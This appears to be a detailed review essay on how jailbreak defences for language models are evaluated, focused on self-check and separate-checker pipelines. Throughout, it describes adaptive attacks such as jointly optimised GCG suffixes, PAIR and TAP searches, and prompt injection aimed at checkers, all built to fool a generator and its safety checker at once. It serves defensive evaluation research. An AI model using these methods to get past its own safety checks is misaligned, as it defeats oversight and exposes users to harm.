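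The recommended figure is the share of pictures on which at least one attack succeeds. The usual figure is the highest success rate that any single attack achieves across all the pictures, and it can never be larger than the recommended one.

Carlini and colleagues include this rule in their 2019 guide, although they note that for image attacks the two figures are often close. The gap may be wider for jailbreaks. A suffix of odd tokens and a role-play story have less in common than two gradient searches over pixels, so they are more likely to succeed on different requests. The budget must also cover all three attacks, because 80% here is the success rate of an attacker who can run all of them.

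### The 2019 checklist

The guide also contains a checklist of errors that its authors had seen in published evaluations. Its main items ask researchers to:

- state a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works;
- attack the whole defence from end to end, with a loss suited to it;
- release the code and the trained model;
- report accuracy when nobody is attacking, and for a defence that rejects inputs, show how accuracy changes with the rejection threshold;
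- plot success against distortion, up to the point where the attack always succeeds;
- check that adaptive attacks do better than all others, picture by picture;
- use attacks that differ in kind, including at least one that needs no gradients;
- double the number of search steps and confirm that the success rate doesn't rise;
- test any new attack on a defence that other researchers have already broken.

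The last item is easy to overlook. When a researcher's new attack fails against their own defence, they can't tell without further tests whether the defence is strong or the attack is useless.

Carlini and colleagues call the items on the list "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defence could probably pass every check, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass them all. The first item is a warning to researchers not to follow the list mindlessly.

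The guide says there is no justification for studying zero-knowledge attackers as a threat model. Carlini and Wagner included them in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against these attackers. According to the guide, the two now regret not making this explicit and discourage citing their paper to support such tests.

### Thirteen defences that fell anyway

The share of defence papers that tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one. The developers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results. Most of the thirteen original papers had tried adaptive attacks, though the case studies note three that included no explicit analysis of them.

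Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. They blame the developers' testing methods, because developers often reran an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking what the new defence had changed. Many of the developers' tests also had more specific flaws.

Some developers tested their defences with attacks whose steps were too small and too few, which made the defences look more robust than they were. One defence combined several classifiers trained to disagree about the less likely classes. Its developers reported 48% accuracy under ten-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, and with 250 it was 10%. Running the attack three times on each picture brought it to 7%, and adding a second attack of a different kind, repeated a few times, brought it to zero.

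Other attempts pursued the wrong goal. One defence had a separate detector for each class and consulted only the one for the class that the classifier had picked. The developers' attack pushed up the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, which wasted effort on detectors that had no say. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time, fooled the classifier into choosing it, and then worked on that class's detector alone. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%. They call a loss consistent if raising it always makes the attack more likely to succeed, and the original loss was not. (In their convention the attacker raises the loss instead of lowering it.)

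Complicated attack goals also made tests weaker. Another detector rejected pictures whose classification changed under random noise or that took too many steps to push into another class. To test it, its developers built an attack loss with four terms, which were hard to satisfy together. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a picture that the classifier confidently got wrong, then searched along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. This attack reduced accuracy to zero without the detector catching any of the pictures.

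The defence closest to a self-check was for speech recognition. It ran one speech recogniser twice, on a whole recording and on its opening part, and rejected the recording if the two transcripts disagreed. Its developers tried three adaptive attacks, which sometimes failed even with unlimited distortion, suggesting a mistake somewhere. Tramèr and colleagues optimised the sound to produce the attacker's chosen text in both transcripts. They succeeded every time, and the median distortion rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536. Running the same model twice added very little protection because the attacker could optimise for both outputs at once.

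Tramèr and colleagues conclude from these cases that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Their informal "no-free-lunch" argument is that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Passing a standard suite of attacks is therefore only a sanity check, even if every attack in it was once adaptive. They also cite AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, which covered four of the same defences. It succeeded only partially on two that the hand-built attacks broke completely, and it couldn't run directly on many of the other defences, including the detectors.

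The argument is strongest against a fixed attack and weaker in practice against a search that learns from the defence's responses, as some automated searches against language models did by 2025. Even then, someone has to decide what the search should reward, and several of the 2020 attempts got this wrong.

### What carries over to language models

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) warned that research on language models could repeat the faulty evaluations seen in work on image classifiers. In both fields, the attacker needs one input that gets past two judgements and can combine them into a single target. For language models, that target is a joint objective for the generator and checker. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results also give a reason to doubt checkers in particular, since the least effective of the ten detectors they tested were the ones that used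 another neural network. They thought this unsurprising, because an attacker who can fool one network can plausibly fool two.

A self-check defence most closely resembles the image detectors when the checker reads the user's request, because those detectors took the same input as the classifier. The resemblance is weaker when the checker reads only the reply.

*Position* (2025) argues that the newer language-model problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the image problems, on which progress was already slow. Several of these differences affect how a tester should interpret a result.

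Because text is discrete, an attacker can't change a word by 1% the way they can brighten a pixel by 1%, so a gradient gives only a rough guide to which word to try next. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, automated attacks still did worse than human jailbreakers in early 2025 and typically fell well short of 100% success even against undefended models. This weakens the most useful sanity check from the image work, which was that an attack must be faulty if it fails even when it can change the picture without limit. In the *SafeDecoding* tests, GCG got harmful replies from an undefended Llama 2 on only 32% of requests, and nobody could tell how many of the other 68% a better search would have succeeded on.

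Searching for an attack on a language model also takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues ran 50,000 gradient steps per picture in under a minute for one MNIST attack, and they consider it meaningless to call a defence stronger because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Searching for a jailbreak can mean running a large model on every candidate, perhaps through a paid service that may close the attacker's account. These demands may be an obstacle to attackers, but a low success rate is meaningful only if the tester states the attack budget. A successful attack within the threat model still refutes a claim of robustness as firmly as it did for images.

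There is no agreed way to measure distance between texts, and jailbreakers can write whatever they like because they have no original message to stay close to. The plot of attack success against distortion therefore has no obvious counterpart, although queries or computing time could replace distortion on the axis. Malware detection may be a better comparison than image recognition. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone disguising malware can change the program freely as long as it still does its damage. Jailbreakers likewise have to get past the checker with a reply that is still useful to them.

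Finally, a program can score an image attack by comparing two labels, but deciding whether a language model's reply is harmful takes judgement. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* cites studies in which language models used as judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can also give many different replies to the same request, so a tester has to decide whether one harmful reply in a hundred attempts counts as a successful attack.

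## Attacking the generator and the checker as one system

Carlini and Wagner beat the image detectors by optimising against the classifier and the detector together. Brown and colleagues later tried the same idea on their own self-check defence. They tested the defence first with attacks that ignored the checker, then with attacks that targeted it. Both rounds used the same models and drew on the same collection of harmful requests, so the gap between the results mostly measures what an attacker gains by targeting the checker too.

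### Results when the attacker ignores the checker

Brown and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and hand-picked 100 harmless ones from more than 200 written by GPT-4. The generators were three open models, Vicuna-7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2. Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 acted as checkers, and each read the request alone, the reply alone, or both. For comparison, the researchers tested Llama Guard 2, a version of Llama 3 trained to label unsafe text, and the moderation services Azure, OpenAI and Perspective.

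They then used GCG to find a suffix for each generator. The suffixes raised the rate of compliance with the harmful requests from 4% to 95% for Vicuna, from 32% to 89% for Mistral and from 0% to 45% for Llama 2.

Checkers that read the request stopped almost all of these attacks. Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged every attacked request, which brought the pipeline's attack success rate to 0% for all three generators. GPT-4 let through a single harmful reply, from Mistral. When the checkers read the reply, alone or with the request, the rates ranged from 0% to 15%. OpenAI's moderation service did far worse, lowering the rate only from 95% to 85% when it read the requests sent to Vicuna.

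An evaluation that stopped here would have reported a drop from 95% to 0% for Vicuna checking its own input. The suffixes were freshly optimised and strong, but they came from a zero-knowledge attacker.

### One objective for two models

GCG needs a number to minimise. Against a generator, that number is a loss, L_G, which falls as the model becomes more likely to open its reply by agreeing to help. A checker can have a loss of its own, L_E, which falls as a verdict of "safe" becomes more likely. The joint objective of Brown and colleagues adds the two:

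L = αL_G + βL_E

The weights α and β set how much the generator and the checker each count in the search. Brown and colleagues made α three times β to give priority to the generator, because they had noticed in another version of the attack that the checker was much easier to fool.

The attacker needs both models to fail on the same input, but minimising a weighted sum of their losses doesn't guarantee that. Suppose each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the attacker's target output, and compare two invented suffixes. Suffix A gives a 90% chance of a compliant opening and a 15% chance of a "safe" verdict. Suffix B gives 55% for each. If the checker returns the more likely verdict, it blocks A and passes B. But with a weight of 3 on the generator's loss and 1 on the checker's, the total is 2.21 for A and 2.39 for B, so the search favours A. Equal weights would favour B (1.20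 against 2.00). The constant c caused a similar problem in the image attacks. A tester who tries only one setting of the weights can't tell whether another would work better.

Researchers still use this kind of objective. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) proposes a defence in which a small "draft" model answers first and the system inspects that answer. The adaptive attack in the paper minimises a loss for the main model plus a weighted loss for the draft model. The two models can have different vocabularies, which would complicate a gradient search because the same string would break into different tokens in each. A model that checks itself has only one vocabulary, and an attacker who downloads it has the gradients for both answering and checking.

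Brown and colleagues tried two alternatives to the joint objective. In the first, they trained a single suffix by alternating between the generator and the checker. They had worried that the tokens would keep flipping between values that suited one model and values that suited the other, but saw no sign of this. In the second, concatenation, they trained a separate suffix for each model and joined the two end to end.

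The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which results belong to which method. The text attributes the highest figure for a checker reading the request, 59%, to concatenation, but the caption describes a suffix with half its tokens aimed at each model, "optimized in-turn". Most likely, the researchers joined two halves and then trained them further, since elsewhere they distinguish this from joining halves without more training. That would mean there were four methods, not three. The inconsistency does not affect the 57% figure for the joint objective.

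The experiments don't match the paper's query-only threat model either, because GCG needs the model's weights. The tests on Vicuna and Llama 2, which anyone can download, involve a white-box attacker.

### When the checker reads the request

The researchers trained each suffix on 100 AdvBench requests and tested it on 100 others. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor. Each suffix was universal, meaning that the same string went on every request, so the attacker has to train it only once.

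The table shows the results when Vicuna and Llama 2 each checked the requests sent to them. The last column is the share of the 100 harmful requests that the checker accepted as safe, calculated from Brown and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Model | Attack | Success against generator alone | Success against pipeline | Accepted by checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Generator only | 95% | 0% | 0% |
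| Vicuna | Joint objective | 81% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna | Two halves, trained further | 61% | 59% | 95% |
| Vicuna | One suffix, trained in turn | 40% | 18% | 54% |
| Llama 2 | Generator only | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Joint objective | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | Two halves, trained further | 16% | 14% | 63% |
| Llama 2 | One suffix, trained in turn | 10% | 4% | 83% |

Vicuna had flagged every harmful request when the suffix targeted only the generator. With the right suffix, it accepted 95 out of 100.

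Pursuing two goals also lowered the attacker's success rate against Vicuna alone, from 95% to 81% with the joint objective and to 61% with the two halves. In the image attacks, adding a second goal mostly increased distortion, while the success rate stayed near 100%. The suffix attacks had no distortion to increase, so the success rate fell instead. A longer suffix or a longer search might recover some of the lost successes.

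The Llama 2 result with the joint objective shows how much the choice of weights can matter. The checker accepted all 100 harmful requests, so all 73 failures were refusals by the generator, and the pipeline's 27% is the generator's own rate. The search could have weighted the generator even more heavily than the three to one it used, so 27% is probably a low estimate of what an attacker could do to this pipeline.

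### When the checker reads the reply

A user doesn't write the reply, so the same suffixes can't reach a checker that reads nothing else. Brown and colleagues showed that an attacker could still influence the text the checker reads. Attack success rose from 0% to 67% when Vicuna checked its own replies, and from 1% to 21% when Llama 2 did. (One caption seems to name Vicuna as the generator throughout, but the text says that each model checked its own replies, and the baseline rates agree with the text.)

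The checkers caught almost none of the harmful replies. Vicuna produced 67 replies that counted as harmful and, as checker, passed all of them. Llama 2 produced 23 and passed 21. Vicuna did worse with the user's message hidden from the checker than in any other placement, although hiding it had seemed a sensible precaution.

The ranking of the defences changed as well. Under the generator-only attack, Vicuna let through nothing when it checked its own replies, while the three moderation services let through between 56% and 86%. Under the new attack, Vicuna's rate rose to 67%, Azure's rose by 8 points, and the other two services' rates fell. The services now let through between 51% and 67%, so none did worse than Vicuna. Brown and colleagues' own figures for reply-only checking therefore contradict their statement that the services and Llama Guard 2 showed larger increases than the self-check.

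That comparison is somewhat unfair to the self-check. Outsiders can't compute gradients for a commercial moderation service, and the generator figures for all three services are identical to Vicuna's. The services therefore seem to have faced an attack built for Vicuna, and an attack built for them might have succeeded more often.

### Does it help to show the checker both texts?

When Vicuna checked the request and the reply together, the same kind of attack raised the success rate only from 3% to 21%, compared with 67% when it checked the reply alone. For Llama 2, the rate rose from 2% to 6%, compared with 21% for the reply alone. The improvement came from the checkers rather than the generators. Vicuna complied more often in this test (80% against 67%), but the checker caught about three-quarters of the harmful replies instead of none.

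The obvious explanation is that the checker's input now included the harmful request in plain words, which showed what the reply was answering, however safe the attacker had made the reply look. The odd-looking suffix in the request may also have helped the checker, since these checkers tended to flag anything that contained one. The attack may also have fitted this placement less well. Brown and colleagues describe training one attack for each checker, and that attack may have been better suited to a checker that read only the reply.

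The advantage shrinks when the other attacks are included. A checker that reads the request is vulnerable to the suffixes from the previous round, some of which worked better. The next table gives the highest rate that any attack in the main results reached for each placement.

| Model | Checker reads | Generator-only attack | Best attack on both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Request | 0% | 59% |
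| Vicuna | Reply | 0% | 67% |
| Vicuna | Both | 3% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | Request | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 2 | Reply | 1% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | Both | 2% | 37% |

Reading both texts is still the best option for Vicuna, though its lead is much smaller than the gap between 21% and 67% suggests, and it is the worst option for Llama 2. No placement is clearly best, and because they didn't all face the same attacks, the order could change again with more effort from the attacker.

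Better evidence that context helps comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It compares two systems for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their checkers are models trained for the job, but the designers faced the same choice about what a checker should read. In the older system, one classifier read requests and another read replies on their own. Attackers had found ways to disguise replies so that they looked harmless without the request, and to scatter a request so that its purpose became clear only once the model began to answer. The newer system therefore used a classifier that read the reply alongside the request.

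Human testers attacked both systems, knowing that both used classifiers as a defence. They looked for jailbreaks that worked across eight target questions, and a jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one, about half the rate.

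These counts are small. If both systems had the same underlying rate and vulnerabilities turned up at random, the newer one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. The systems also differed in more than context. The newer one used a larger model to read replies, which raised the compute needed to run it by about 50%, and the two guarded different versions of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the guarded model mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. The larger reply checker is harder to rule out as a cause of the difference.

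The newer system also took more effort to break. Testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions in the older system, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one in the newer system, and it took 100 hours. Context probably helps against disguised replies, because a checker that can't see the request has too little information to recognise them. It is less clear that context helps against a suffix optimised to make the checker answer "safe".

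### Is the defended pipeline still safer?

Brown and colleagues conclude that their defence still works under attack, because the defended pipeline did better than an undefended generator. For Vicuna, the worst result was 67% with the checker and 95% without it.

Part of this conclusion needed no experiment, because a checker that can only block replies can't make an input more successful. If a harmful reply gets through the pipeline, the generator must have produced it. An attack's success rate with the checker can therefore never exceed its rate without the checker, however bad the checker is. Brown and colleagues also suggest that Azure's service may make a model less safe, which is impossible in this set-up for the same reason. In the test they cite, the rate was 57% both with and without the service.

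What a developer needs to know is how far the checker lowers the worst case. Let W(G) be the highest success rate that any attack within the threat model could reach against the generator on these 100 requests, and let W(P) be the same for the pipeline. Any attack that someone runs gives a lower bound on W. For Vicuna checking requests, that gives

59% ≤ W(P) ≤ W(G) ≤ 100%

The checker therefore lowers the worst case by at most 41 points, and perhaps by nothing. When Vicuna checks replies, the most it can achieve is 33 points. The generator-only test had suggested 95 points for both. (These bounds take the paper's scoring at face value, and it counts any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful.)

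The Llama 2 results show how easily a comparison with the undefended generator can mislead. In an appendix, Brown and colleagues joined three pairs of suffixes and tested them on a pipeline with Llama 2 as both generator and checker. The attack success rates were 44%, 35% and 20%, compared with 45% for the undefended generator. On 100 requests, 44% and 45% differ by one reply, so by this comparison the checker had almost no effect.

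But the same suffixes succeeded against the generator alone 66%, 51% and 32% of the time. Two of the three beat the suffix trained specifically for the generator, so the 45% was only a loose lower bound. Comparing the best attack on each system gives 66% without the checker and 44% with it, which makes the defence look better. The wide spread between the three pairs also suggests that trying more pairs would have found a stronger attack.

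Brown and colleagues say their attacks "are not the strongest possible" and present them as a baseline demonstration that the defence doesn't make a model weaker. That description is fair, but a baseline demonstration can't support their other conclusion, that self-evaluation is the strongest current defence "even when attacked". Llama Guard 2 did better in one of their own tests. When the checker read both texts and the attack used two halves with further training, Vicuna let through 49% and Llama Guard 2 let through 12%. The highest rate they report for Llama Guard 2 in any test is 28%.

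Some of the adaptive attacks were also weaker than the attack that ignored the checker, which was a warning sign in the image work. When the checker read both the request and the response, the suffix trained against each model in turn got past Vicuna 2% of the time, compared with 3% for the generator-only suffix. With GPT-4 as the checker, two of the three adaptive methods succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 7% for the generator-only suffix. Brown and colleagues say that the joint objective raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 0% to 10%, but the 0% comes from tests in which GPT-4 read only the request. The matching comparison is from 7% to 10%, or three more requests out of 100. This result is little evidence of how GPT-4 would do against an attacker who could optimise against it, because the suffixes were evidently built for Vicuna.

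In *PRP*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) tested models that checked replies using the question from *LLM Self Defense*. In most settings, their attacks succeeded at least as often as ordinary attacks had with no checker. By 2025, Nasr and colleagues had beaten 12 defences of various kinds, most of them more than 90% of the time.

A different attack can also raise a low measured success rate, even with a smaller search. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a guard model with 8 billion parameters that checked both the requests to Vicuna and its replies. They ran two attacks that took the guard into account. One recombined stock sentences around the harmful request, testing about 720 candidates for each request, and succeeded 3% of the time. The other had a language model rewrite the request, testing 24 candidates, and succeeded 19% of the time.

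The recombining attack failed in all 300 attempts against Llama 2 with all seven of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards in place. They report finding no successful attack within the stated budget, rather than a success rate of zero. For this attack alone, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to about 1.2%.

### Do the generator and the checker fail together?

A self-check would be pointless if whatever got a model to write harmful text also got it to approve the text. The generator-only results suggest that this doesn't happen automatically. Of the 100 attacked requests, Vicuna complied with 95 but flagged all of them when asked whether they were safe.

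That fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models have separate signals for refusal and harmfulness. Chua and colleagues found that the two signals diverge in certain layers, and saw the same structure in five model families. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features. The features linked to refusal became much less active when a jailbreak succeeded, but barely changed when one failed.

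However, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 may have achieved perfect detection by reacting to the strange text as much as to the harm. They also flagged all 100 harmless requests when Brown and colleagues added a trained suffix to those requests.

Whichever explanation is right, the checker's judgement was reliable only while nobody was attacking it. A signal inside the model is no safer. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested several safeguards, including a probe, a simple classifier that read the activations from one of the model's middle layers. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests to Vicuna. When the attacker's search took the probe into account, it blocked none of 300, because the search had moved every score into the range the probe treated as harmless.

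The adaptive results make it possible to ask whether the two roles fail on the same requests. Let p_G be the share of attacked requests on which the generator complies and p_E the share that the checker accepts. For a checker that reads the same input as the generator, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation

ASR of the pipeline = p_G · p_E + ρ · √( p_G(1 − p_G) · p_E(1 − p_E) )

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. If they are unrelated, ρ is zero and the rates simply multiply.

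For Vicuna under the joint objective, multiplying gives 0.81 × 0.69, or 56%, and the measured rate was 57%. For the two halves it gives 58%, and the measured rate was 59%. For the suffix trained in turn it gives 22%, compared with 18%. The correlations are 0.06, 0.10 and −0.15, all within what chance could produce on 100 requests. Llama 2 is less tidy. Its correlation is 0.22 for the two halves and −0.38 for the suffix trained in turn, though that last figure rests on only ten successes against the generator. (It has no correlation under the joint objective, because the checker accepted everything.)

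So there is no consistent sign that the requests which get past Vicuna or Llama 2 as generator are also the ones the same model misjudges as checker. The suffix links the two failures. The checker always flags suffixes from an attacker who ignores it, but usually accepts suffixes from an attacker who includes it in the attack. A developer therefore could not use a correlation measured on the first kind of suffix to draw conclusions about the second.

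Using a different model as the checker might make the attacker's job harder. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable different models were to the same prompts. For four pairs of models trained by the same recipe, human labels gave correlations between 0.42 and 0.54. Squared, these mean that one model's weaknesses account for only about 18% to 29% of the variation in the other's. Even a checker trained by the same recipe as the generator would therefore have different weaknesses on a fixed set of prompts. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence, though. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured correlated errors between such models. A modest correlation on prompts that target neither model also doesn't limit an attacker who optimises against both.

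Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that testing two safeguards separately can't show whether any single input beats both, because an attacker who faces each one alone will find a different input for each. Comparing the results shows only whether both fail on the same harmful requests. They therefore attacked whole systems as well. With six safeguards around Vicuna, not including the guard model, they predicted the attack success rate by counting the requests on which every safeguard had failed separately. The predicted rate was 47%, but attacking the six together succeeded 57% of the time. On Llama 2, the predicted rate was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%.

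The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search probably explains a good part of it. Two runs of their attack on undefended Vicuna each succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the results had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests. The researchers predicted the same rate for two of the pairs of safeguards they tested, but those pairs let through 75% and 76% of requests when the safeguards in each pair were attacked together. A request can drop out of the prediction because one of the separate searches failed by chance. Whether the gap comes from chance or interactions, the prediction makes the defence look stronger than it is, and attacking the assembled pipeline avoids this error.

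## Defences that restate, reason about or revise before answering

A yes-or-no checker gives the attacker a clear target, because a single word decides whether the reply reaches the user. Several later defences instead ask a model to pick out the harmful part of a request, state what the user wants, guess the request from the reply, or rewrite a bad answer. Writing this extra text may help the model notice harm that a quick verdict would miss. It also makes the defence harder to test, because a researcher attacking the whole pipeline has to work out what text to aim for.

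### SelfDefend's second reader

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that sends each request to two models at once. The generator starts on an answer, which the system holds back. Meanwhile, the checker reads only the request. If the checker outputs "No", meaning it found no problem, the system releases the answer. A "No" is quick to write, so the average extra delay was under 0.1 seconds with the team's own trained checkers.

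The checker uses one of two prompts. The direct prompt asks it to copy out the part of the request that breaks its safety rules. The intent prompt asks it to summarise in one sentence what the user really wants, then judge that summary. When the checker finds something, the user gets a refusal that quotes it. This may help an innocent user, but it also shows an attacker what triggered the block.

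The idea rests on an argument the same group made in an earlier paper, *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They reasoned that every jailbreak must contain a harmful request and that a model can find it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three jailbreaks and one harmless text. Both models answered correctly each time, and the group claimed a defence against all existing jailbreaks. They left for later work the problem of attackers who know about the defence and plant instructions for the checker.

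The full study was much larger, with ten kinds of attack and at least 100 harmful prompts for each. When GPT-3.5 played both roles with the intent prompt, the average attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 23.6%. When GPT-4 played both roles with the direct prompt, it fell from 31.5% to 5.0%. The results gave less support to the original argument. DrAttack breaks a request into pieces that look harmless on their own, and its success rate on GPT-3.5 was 78% both with and without a checker using the direct prompt.

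GPT-4 is expensive to run on every request, so the team trained two smaller checkers, one for the direct prompt and one for the intent prompt. Each is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on GPT-4's answers to most of a set of 38,961 prompts. With these checkers protecting GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 15% for the direct version and 13% for the intent version. The share of 805 ordinary requests that got an answer fell from 97.7% to 94.8% with the direct version and to 97.5% with the intent version.

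### How far SelfDefend's adaptive tests went

Unlike most proposals of this kind, the paper includes several adaptive tests, all on the trained checkers. The most relevant test ran three black-box attacks against the whole pipeline: PAIR; TAP, which explores a branching tree of PAIR-style edits; and LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates existing jailbreak templates. The table compares the results with those from the same attacks aimed only at the generator.

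| Generator | Checker | PAIR | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 7% → 22% | 17% → 20% | 3% → 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | Intent | 12% → 25% | 20% → 18% | 3% → 14% |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 15% → 20% | 15% → 19% | 2% → 8% |
| GPT-4 | Intent | 19% → 24% | 16% → 15% | 3% → 6% |
| Llama 2 | Direct | 22% → 21% | 18% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
| Llama 2 | Intent | 21% → 23% | 14% → 22% | 1% → 1% |
| Mistral 7B | Direct | 12% → 27% | 21% → 24% | 1% → 10% |
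| Mistral 7B | Intent | 8% → 20% | 21% → 18% | 0% → 2% |

Across the 24 comparisons, the average attack success rate rose from 11% to 17% when the attacker knew the defence. This loss is real but small compared with the collapses in the image work. In five cases the informed attack did worse than the uninformed one, by at most three requests in 100, which could easily be chance.

These tests left out the attack that had done best against the direct checker. DrAttack, without adapting to the checker at all, succeeded 62% of the time when that checker protected GPT-3.5 and 58% when it protected GPT-4. The highest figure in the table is 27%. DrAttack's 62% is therefore the better lower bound on the direct checker's worst case with GPT-3.5. (The scoring counted replies without a stock refusal phrase as successes, which may flatter the attack.)

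The researchers also used GCG. They optimised one string against the generator and another against the checker, rather than attacking the pipeline as one system, then put both strings into the same prompt. With Llama 2 as the generator, this raised GCG's success rate against the direct version from 4% to 32%. The paper's discussion gives only the average over GCG and two other attacks, which is 19%.

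Against the intent version, the same method succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 9% for GCG when it ignored the checker. By the standards of the image work, that suggests the attack was faulty. The fault is probably in the output the search aimed for, which was a summary from the checker that named the harmful goal, followed by the answer "No". An attacker only needs the "No", and a checker that has just spelled out the harm is unlikely to give it. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in tests of image defences.

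In a further test, GCG attacked the checkers alone. It got past the trained checkers 8% and 9% of the time, but past the yes-or-no question from *LLM Self Defense* 99% of the time. This gap suggests that the training helped. The direct checker's worst case must be well above 8%, though. In the test with two strings, 32% of requests got through the whole pipeline, so the checker must have accepted at least that many, and an attack on the checker alone should do at least as well.

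The team also returned to the problem they had left open, using an automated prompt-injection tool to distract the checkers. It got 21% of plainly harmful requests past the direct checker and 17% past the intent checker. Wang, Wu and colleagues call these rates low. The rates measure only the checker, and a generator might well refuse such plain requests even if the checker lets them through.

SelfDefend was tested against attacks on the whole pipeline, but only black-box searches, two of which used Vicuna-13B, a small chatbot from 2023, to write the attacks. No test used gradients to optimise an attack against the model and its checker jointly, although Llama 2 and the checkers built from it would have allowed this. The claim of robustness to adaptive attacks holds for the searches in the table but is untested against stronger attacks.

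### Guessing the request from the reply

SelfDefend's checker reads text that the attacker wrote. Backtranslation tries to avoid this. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, start from the observation that models usually refuse a harmful request in plain words, and try to recover those plain words from the reply. The procedure has four steps:

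1. The generator answers the request. If it refuses, the system returns a fixed refusal.
2. Another model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have produced it, choosing the most harmful guess if there are several.
3. The generator answers the guessed request.
4. If it refuses this time, the user gets the fixed refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

No model has to classify anything, because the check relies on the generator's existing tendency to refuse. The attacker can influence the check only through the reply. A successful attack therefore needs a harmful reply that leads to a guessed prompt the generator will answer.

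A bad guess can also block an innocent user, so the designers added a filter. Write x' for the guessed request and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the original reply. The system computes

ℓ = (1/N) · Σ log P(yᵢ | x', y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

over the first N tokens, where P is the probability that the generator assigns to each token. If ℓ is at or below −2, the system decides that the guess doesn't fit the reply, skips the check and releases the reply. An average of −2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. The filter raised the quality score on ordinary questions from 6.11 to 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.80 for no defence, and at this setting the defence still stopped 94% of attacks.

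But that 94% came from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. The filter gives an informed attacker another way to get past it, since a reply that produces an ill-fitting guess goes straight to the user. A tester would want to count separately the harmful replies that get through this way.

Wang, Bai and colleagues ran PAIR in both ways on 50 harmful requests. The next table shows attack success rates for Vicuna-13B, converted from their defence success rates. "Response check" means the generator rates the harm in its own reply. SmoothLLM sends the generator several randomly altered copies of the request and refuses if the generator refuses most of them. Paraphrasing has another model reword the request before the generator sees it.

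| Defence | PAIR aimed at the generator | PAIR aimed at the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% |
| Response check | 68% | 94% |
| SmoothLLM | 24% | 98% |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 96% |
| Backtranslation | 6% | 44% |

Three of the defences lost all their measurable benefit once the attacker could see their effects, while backtranslation kept about half of its benefit. Successful attacks on backtranslation rose from 3 to 22 out of 50 requests. That increase is far too large to be chance, although the 95% interval around the 44% rate is wide, from about 30% to 59%. Backtranslation did better with better-trained generators. The attack success rate rose from 12% to 24% with GPT-3.5 and from 2% to 6% with Llama 2, which makes sense because the method relies on the generator's own refusals.

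The researchers did not run GCG against the complete defence. GCG works by raising a probability, and they explain that one is hard to define for a pipeline that writes a reply, then a guess, then another reply. They call this a limitation and ask for stronger white-box attacks. They also expect the defence to struggle with replies in cipher, which the guessing model may be unable to read.

### Stating the intention first

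*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage defence. The model first states the essential intention of the request, with attention to safety, ethics and law, without answering it. A second instruction then asks it to answer while keeping to its safety rules. There is no separate verdict on the request. The attacker's text is in the model's context at both stages, and the second stage also includes anything that text caused the model to write in the first.

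On Vicuna-7B, the defence cut the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 79.0% to 2.9%. The success rate of DeepInception, the role-play template that had often beaten Vicuna's yes-or-no check, fell from 90% to zero. The defence was weakest against AutoDAN, which still succeeded 10.5% of the time.

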